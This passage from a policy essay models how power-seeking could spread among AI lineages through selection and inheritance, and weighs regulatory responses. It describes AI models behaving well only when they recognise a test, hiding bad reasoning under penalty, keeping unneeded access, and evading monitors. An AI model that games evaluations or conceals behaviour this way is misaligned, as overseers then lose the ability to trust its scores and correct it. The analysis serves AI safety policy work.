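where λ is the fraction of the gap that learning closes in each generation, and Δ is the better lineage's initial advantage in average log growth. In the example Δ is 0.081, so learning must close more than 7.8 percent of the gap. If it closes only 1 percent, the population needs 223 generations to cut the lost growth by 99 percent, compared with 145 under selection alone. Slow learning can delay adaptation because it makes the outdated lineage more like the better one, which reduces the variation that selection acts on. Even when the condition holds, Lo and Zhao prove the ranking of expected times only for sufficiently strict targets.

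The advantage of search over learning comes partly from the model's assumption that every variant is better than the version it came from. Real modifications to AI systems often make them worse. An agent with only one variant has nothing to choose between, but the time still falls from 22 generations to 6.2 because that variant closes a quarter of the gap on average. The model also leaves out mutation, which could give selection new behaviours to work with.

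Extra variants bring diminishing returns. Going from one variant to twenty reduces the time from 6.2 generations to only about 3.7. If each variant adds 5 percent to the cost of a generation, the total cost in this example is lowest with five. An agent optimizing only for speed would create as many variants as it could.

Faster adaptation is harmful if the evaluator rewards the wrong behaviour. Suppose the best choice is still 60 percent, but the evaluator prefers variants close to 55 percent. Lo and Zhao prove that the agent approaches the wrong target at the same long-run rate as it would approach the right one. More variants only bring it to 55 percent sooner, while its measured performance keeps improving.

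Selection eventually corrects the mistake in this model, because the lineage that chooses the first action 60 percent of the time grows faster. But its log growth per generation is only about 0.005 higher than that of a lineage that chooses it 55 percent of the time, a sixteenth of the original advantage. Starting from one individual in 10,000, it would need about 1,800 generations to reach half of the population. The correction also depends on the behaviour people want making lineages grow faster. If power-seeking helps AI lineages grow, selection would reinforce an evaluator's failure to penalise it.

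### How far has self-design gone?

No company has reported an AI system that designs its successor without human help. The most detailed figures on partial progress come from Anthropic, which published a prototype R&D Automation Index in September 2026. The index uses Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a model can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

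As Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or higher, and none was at AL5. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction.

Anthropic reported these figures about itself and used its own models to produce them. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes the method. Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated the level of automation. If Claude tends to overestimate its own contribution, the index will be too high. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads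 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges that there is no standard method and that having AI evaluate AI-generated work is risky. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to let independent evaluators monitor such figures from inside the company.

In November 2026, METR published an independent study of Anthropic after an 11-week investigation with access to confidential research and unreleased models. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the 95 percent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with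 help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but cautioned that this figure was uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that Anthropic redacted some findings, including the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot fully check the study.

Development can speed up without AI models choosing what their successors will be like. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important stages of training. In Harris's terms, people still shape the design kernel as well as the fitness function.

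However, AI could influence the next generation well before it reaches AL5. A model that leads the work of generating training data or writing reward tests can affect its successor's behaviour even if a person approves the result. At Anthropic, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August, and an automated monitor checked each action before it took effect. It blocked about one decision in 47,000. Such a monitor can stop a dangerous command, but it may miss the kind of small bias in training data that causes subliminal learning. METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

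## Which terms can policy change, and what would each change do?

As long as people allocate most computing power and approve new models, policy can affect both terms of the Price equation. It can slow the growth of power-seeking lineages, make lineages more alike, or change what successors inherit. The table shows each approach applied to lineages A, B and C, whose average power-seeking score would otherwise rise from 0.23 to 0.272 in the first cycle.

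| Policy | Selection term | Transmission term | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | +0.042 | 0 | +0.042 |
| Hold C's fitness to 1.0 | −0.002 | 0 | −0.002 |
| Bar C from deployment | −0.088 | 0 | −0.088 |
| Halve the spread of scores, if growth stays the same | +0.021 | 0 | +0.021 |
| Halve the spread of scores, if power-seeking drives growth | +0.010 | 0 | +0.010 |
| Halve heritability | +0.042 | −0.021 | +0.021 |
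| Lower every successor's score by 0.05 | +0.042 | −0.050 | −0.008 |

### Slowing the most power-seeking lineage

With a fitness of 1.0, C runs on the same number of chips as before. Mean fitness falls from 1.20 to 1.06, and the covariance between fitness and power-seeking falls from 0.05 to −0.0018, so the selection term is about −0.002. Average power-seeking stops rising only if C's fitness stays below about 1.02. If C could still grow as fast as B, by a factor of 1.2, the average would rise by 0.012, because A seeks power least and grows most slowly.

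Barring C gives it a fitness of 0. A and B then make up the whole population, with an average score of 0.142. Most of this gain comes immediately. In the next cycle, the average rises by 0.004, because B grows faster than A and scores higher. A limit on growth also has to stay in place. If a regulator held C's fitness to 1.0 for one cycle and then lifted the limit, the average would rise by 0.039 in the following cycle, almost as much as with no policy.

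Few governments control the whole market, but moving some of C's customers to A can be enough to stop the average from rising. If a tenth of C's computing power in the next cycle went to A, the average would rise by 0.028 rather than 0.042. Each further tenth would reduce the rise by another 0.014, and moving about 29 percent in total would eliminate it.

Governments could cause such a shift by refusing to buy agents that exceed their permissions. But C's maker might use the freed chips to serve private customers at a lower price. C would then keep its share of computing power, and the rule would protect government offices without changing the population.

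Liability makes a company pay for the damage when its agent breaks into someone else's computers. In the earlier example of lineages D to G, power-seeking spread because more capable models sought more power, and customers valued capability twice as much as they disliked power-seeking. To stop the rise, liability would have to double the direct penalty on power-seeking, from a slope of −0.5 to −1. Developers could also stop it by halving the covariance between capability and power-seeking. Liability depends on victims discovering what an agent did and tracing it to the agent's owner, so it would do little about access that an agent keeps without being noticed.

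### Making lineages more alike

Halving the spread of scores moves each score halfway to the average, which puts A at 0.165, B at 0.215 and C at 0.415. The effect on selection depends on why the lineages grow at different rates.

If C grows fastest because it is cheap, changing its power-seeking score does not affect its growth. Halving the differences in score therefore halves the covariance, and the average score rises by 0.021.

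If power-seeking itself makes lineages grow, along the fitted line with a slope of 1.385, halving the differences in score also halves the differences in fitness. The fitnesses become about 1.11, 1.18 and 1.46. Because both sets of differences have halved, the covariance falls to a quarter of its original value, from 0.05 to 0.0125, and the average score rises by 0.010. Nobody yet knows which case is closer to the real market.

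Either way, A and B, which together hold 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, become more power-seeking. A's score rises from 0.1 to 0.165 and B's from 0.2 to 0.215. A regulator that prescribed one standard training recipe could have this effect on the most cautious developers. Lowering only the highest score would be better. Suppose C's developer replaces C with a successor that scores 0.35 instead of 0.6. The average falls by 0.029 in the first cycle, and the standard deviation ends at 0.10 instead of 0.21. If the growth rates stay the same, the average rises by 0.023 in the next cycle, compared with 0.048 without the change.

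### The case for variety and the case against it

Variety among models lets selection lower average power-seeking as well as raise it. When A and C swapped scores in an earlier example, so that the fastest-growing lineage sought power least, selection lowered the average by 0.042. With half the spread in scores, it would lower the average by only 0.021. A regulator who made all models similar while the market favoured power-seeking would therefore slow the decline in power-seeking if customers later turned against it. Similarly, reducing variety in any trait people want, such as accuracy, would slow its improvement by selection.

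Similar models may also fail together. Lo and Zhao assume shared failures among the copies within a lineage, but separate lineages could have the same weakness if their developers used the same data or infrastructure. Suppose each of three lineages has a 5 percent chance of a serious failure in a cycle. All three will fail in the same cycle about once in 8,000 cycles if the failures are independent, but once in 20 if a single shared flaw causes them.

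However, independence raises the chance that at least one of the three fails, from 5 percent if they share a flaw to 14 percent if their failures are independent. Variety helps if the main danger is a general loss of service, or a flaw that every monitor overlooks because the monitors are AI models too, but it increases the risk if one runaway model is enough to cause a catastrophe.

This tradeoff is easier to manage if policy treats power-seeking separately from other differences between models. Variety in power-seeking scores has little value in itself, whereas variety in training data, architectures and suppliers protects against shared failures. Setting a maximum power-seeking score and letting developers choose how to meet it would preserve more of the useful variety than telling them how to build their models. The limit would still discourage some designs, and developers might all adopt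 the cheapest way to meet it.

### Changing what successors inherit

Halving heritability also halves the rise but does not reverse it, because it moves the successors of both low-scoring and high-scoring models towards the average.

Limits on distillation would be a blunt way to reduce heritability. A developer who cannot train on C's answers is less likely to copy its power-seeking, but a limit that also covered A would block one of the cheapest ways to copy good behaviour. Subliminal learning generally requires the teacher and student to share a base model, so the companies most at risk are those that train new models on the output of their own old ones. A rule against distilling competitors' models would miss most of these cases.

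Lowering every successor's score by a fixed amount reverses the direction of change, but only for a short time. After two cuts of 0.05, A's score reaches zero. In the third cycle, selection adds 0.051, so even cutting every lineage by the full 0.05 would not offset it. Developers would have to make larger cuts to C's score.

The result therefore depends on which developers take part. If the developers of A and B each lower their successors' scores by 0.05 and C's developer does not, the average still rises by 0.006 in the first cycle. The gap between C and its rivals also widens, which raises the selection term in the second cycle from 0.048 to 0.053.

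Tests of derived models could help by preventing score increases. Suppose that heritability is 0.5 but no developer may release a successor that scores higher than its predecessor, so A's and B's successors stay at 0.1 and 0.2. C's successor can still fall to 0.415, and the average falls by 0.011 instead of rising by 0.021. In AISI's data, such a rule would have caught the temporary rise in Claude Sonnet 4's score without changing the product line's final score.

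### What existing rules can do

The European Union has the most direct legal power over growth. The European Commission's *Article 93*, which gives the text of the AI Act as of July 2026, says the Commission may ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its existing obligations, reduce a large-scale risk that an official evaluation has found, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This power took effect on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*. The European Commission's *Article 92* says the Commission can also appoint independent experts to evaluate a model and request access to it, including its source code.

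The EU can act on the selection term by having a model withdrawn, which lowers its fitness, and on the transmission term by having the provider reduce the model's risk, which changes the next version. Before requesting either measure, the EU's AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider, and the Commission can make the provider's promises binding. The provider could therefore end up giving the model safety training even if the case began with the threat of a ban.

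The power to act on risk requires "serious and substantiated concern" about the model. Average power-seeking could rise by a few points a year without any single model meeting that standard, even if the trend was worrying. Withdrawing a model from the EU market would also leave the provider free to use the same chips elsewhere.

Illinois was the first US state to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, but it has no comparable power to withdraw a model on safety grounds. The governor signed the law on 6 July 2026. It takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin in 2028. They apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations.

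Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors will check whether a developer has followed the Act's requirements, including the developer's own published safety framework. The Act does not require them to score a model's power-seeking. A developer could pass the audit even if each new model sought more power than the last, as long as its framework allowed this. But if the developer promised in its framework that no successor would exceed a certain power-seeking score, the auditors would have to check that promise.

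The framework also covers only catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in one incident. A model that evades its developer's control counts only if it could do harm on that scale. An agent that keeps a password it no longer needs would usually fall far below the threshold.

Fines under the law are too small to change a large company's growth much. The maximum for a first violation, $1 million, is 0.2 percent of the revenue of the smallest company that must undergo audits. Publicity could have more effect. Developers must publish a redacted copy of each audit and a summary of its findings, which could change the covariance if customers read the reports and switch away from developers with poor results.

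The White House Accord on Super Intelligence acts mainly on the transmission term. Six companies signed it on 29 September 2026, and Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists them as Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. They agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee. The controls should prevent models from hacking or gaining unintended access to technical systems, behavior that is closer to everyday power-seeking than what the Illinois definition covers.

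The accord is voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. Two signatories could therefore report success on tests that are not comparable. The accord also leaves out every developer outside the United States, including Alibaba, whose Qwen models many people fine-tune. If one of them makes the equivalent of lineage C, average power-seeking could rise even if every signatory keeps its promises.

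The companies plan to meet regularly to set standards, which could produce a common test. But Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The firm adds that California passed laws in October to create a process for validating AI auditors.

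The United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI in early December. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House in July, would cover models above the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the original version would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for audits and incident reports. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, announced a revision that would keep stronger state laws in force, but its full text was not yet public.

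The duration of any limit on state laws would matter. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, who objected to a three-year limit because "Three years is a lifetime in AI." Three years is twelve three-month cycles, and in the three-lineage example C takes over almost the whole population in ten cycles. Both parties have shown interest in mandatory rules for the most advanced models, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the scope and timing as uncertain because Democrats will control Congress while a Republican remains president.

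### Open-weight descendants

Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can copy and fine-tune them, so rules that work through the developer become much less effective. Suppose C's weights are public and a regulator bars its developer from running the model. If unofficial copies use half the computing power that C would otherwise have used, C's fitness is 0.85 instead of 0, and the average score falls by 0.013 instead of 0.088. If they use more than about 60 percent, the average rises despite the ban. The EU can ask a provider to withdraw such a model, but the provider cannot delete copies that other people have already downloaded.

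Illinois law covers the original release of such a model but much less of what happens to it afterward. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy. A large developer therefore has to publish a summary of its risk assessment when it releases the weights, and again for any substantially modified version. The developer's framework must explain how it decides which changes are substantial. A hobbyist who fine-tunes the weights does not need a framework or an audit, because those duties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million.

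It is less clear whether the hobbyist has any duties under the law. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning, so a small modification of a very large model could count as a frontier model. The Illinois General Assembly considered an amendment under which the original developer would not have been responsible for versions made by unaffiliated people, and those people would have had to comply if their versions met the definition. The final definition omits this language. Even if the hobbyist is covered, the required report is short and lists details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.

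Licences and documentation are weak substitutes. Many derived models on Hugging Face have different licence terms from their parents, so a ban on dangerous uses may be dropped in the first round of fine-tuning. Laufer and colleagues also found that model cards, the documents that describe a model's uses and risks, tend to get shorter and rely more on templates as models are successively modified. A third of the models had no card. Finding out whether a derived model seeks power would usually require testing it.

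Testing every derived model would be expensive, but most have few users and no descendants of their own. A site such as Hugging Face could test a model once its downloads passed a threshold, and again when a modified version became popular. Cloud companies could apply the same rule to models that use a lot of computing power on their servers. Such tests would miss models that people run on their own machines, but doing that on a large scale still needs many chips.

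### Policies act on the measured score

Regulators cannot see a model's true tendency to seek power, so their rules have to rely on tests. Suppose a regulator reduces each lineage's fitness by k times its measured score, m, for instance by limiting its access to chips. The selection term for the true score, z, becomes

(Cov(w, z) − k Cov(m, z))/(w̄ − k m̄)

where w and w̄ are the fitness and mean fitness before the policy, and m̄ is the average measured score. If the test is accurate, a k of 1.385 cancels the covariance in the three-lineage example and the average stops rising. If C behaves well when it recognises a test and measures 0.35 instead of its true 0.6, the average still rises by 0.027.

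The policy also selects for models that do well on tests. If two versions of C both have a true score of 0.6, but one measures 0.6 and the other 0.35, their fitnesses under the same policy are 0.87 and 1.22. If the second version starts with 1 percent of C's computing power, it reaches half in about 14 cycles, during which C's measured score falls and its behaviour stays the same. Halving the penalty would lengthen this to 36 cycles. Lo and Zhao similarly find that harsh penalties can favour models that only appear to comply, because models that truly comply are still penalised when the test is wrong.

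A penalty in training can have the same effect within a single model. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalised models for bad behaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the behaviour instead of giving it up.

Even an honest developer can benefit from errors in the test. Suppose a regulator bars any model that scores above 0.5, and the test has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A model with a true score of 0.6 passes 16 percent of the time. If the developer prepares five such versions and needs only one to pass, the chance rises to 58 percent. The version that passes is no safer than the others, and a second test would probably give it a higher score.

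Regulators could therefore retest models that pass narrowly, limit the number of attempts, and keep a separate set of test scenarios whose results never affect a model's access to the market. If scores improved on the official test but not on the separate one, developers would be learning how to pass that particular test. Reports of real incidents provide another check, although they miss behaviour that nobody notices. Independent evaluators with access to unreleased models and training records would find it easier to tell a real improvement from a well-hidden problem. The Illinois auditors will have access to the unredacted documents behind a developer's public reports.

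### Which measures are most promising?

Correcting successors looks like the best place to start. In AISI's data, changes between releases moved scores more than selection could have in one cycle. Developers already do this work, and existing rules are mostly meant to make them do it more reliably. But one careless release can undo several careful ones, so tests before each release matter more than an annual audit.

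Restrictions on growth are more useful as a backup when a developer will not or cannot correct its model. Barring C has by far the largest effect in the example, but it also removes whatever C did well. If no other lineage took over C's work, total computing power in use would shrink by 14 percent instead of growing by 20 percent. Regulators would also need strong evidence to defend such a decision, and for an open-weight model they would have to act before the weights were public.

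Procurement is weaker than a ban but probably easier to introduce, because a government can change what it buys without regulating the whole industry. It also rewards developers for making careful models, which a ban does not. Liability could similarly lead private customers to choose careful models, but courts may take years to settle what an owner owes for an agent's actions.

General limits on variety or inheritance are harder to justify because they weaken selection without changing its direction. They would be harmful if safer lineages grew faster. It makes more sense to limit distillation from a particular model with a known fault, since the developer can then choose a better teacher.

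The choice depends on the covariance between growth and power-seeking, which no government currently collects data on. If it is close to zero, restricting growth would give up a lot for little benefit, and regulators could concentrate on new releases. If it is large and positive, corrections would have to become stronger every few cycles to hold average power-seeking steady. Developers could report each model's computing power confidentially alongside its test results, but neither the Illinois law nor the White House accord includes such a provision.
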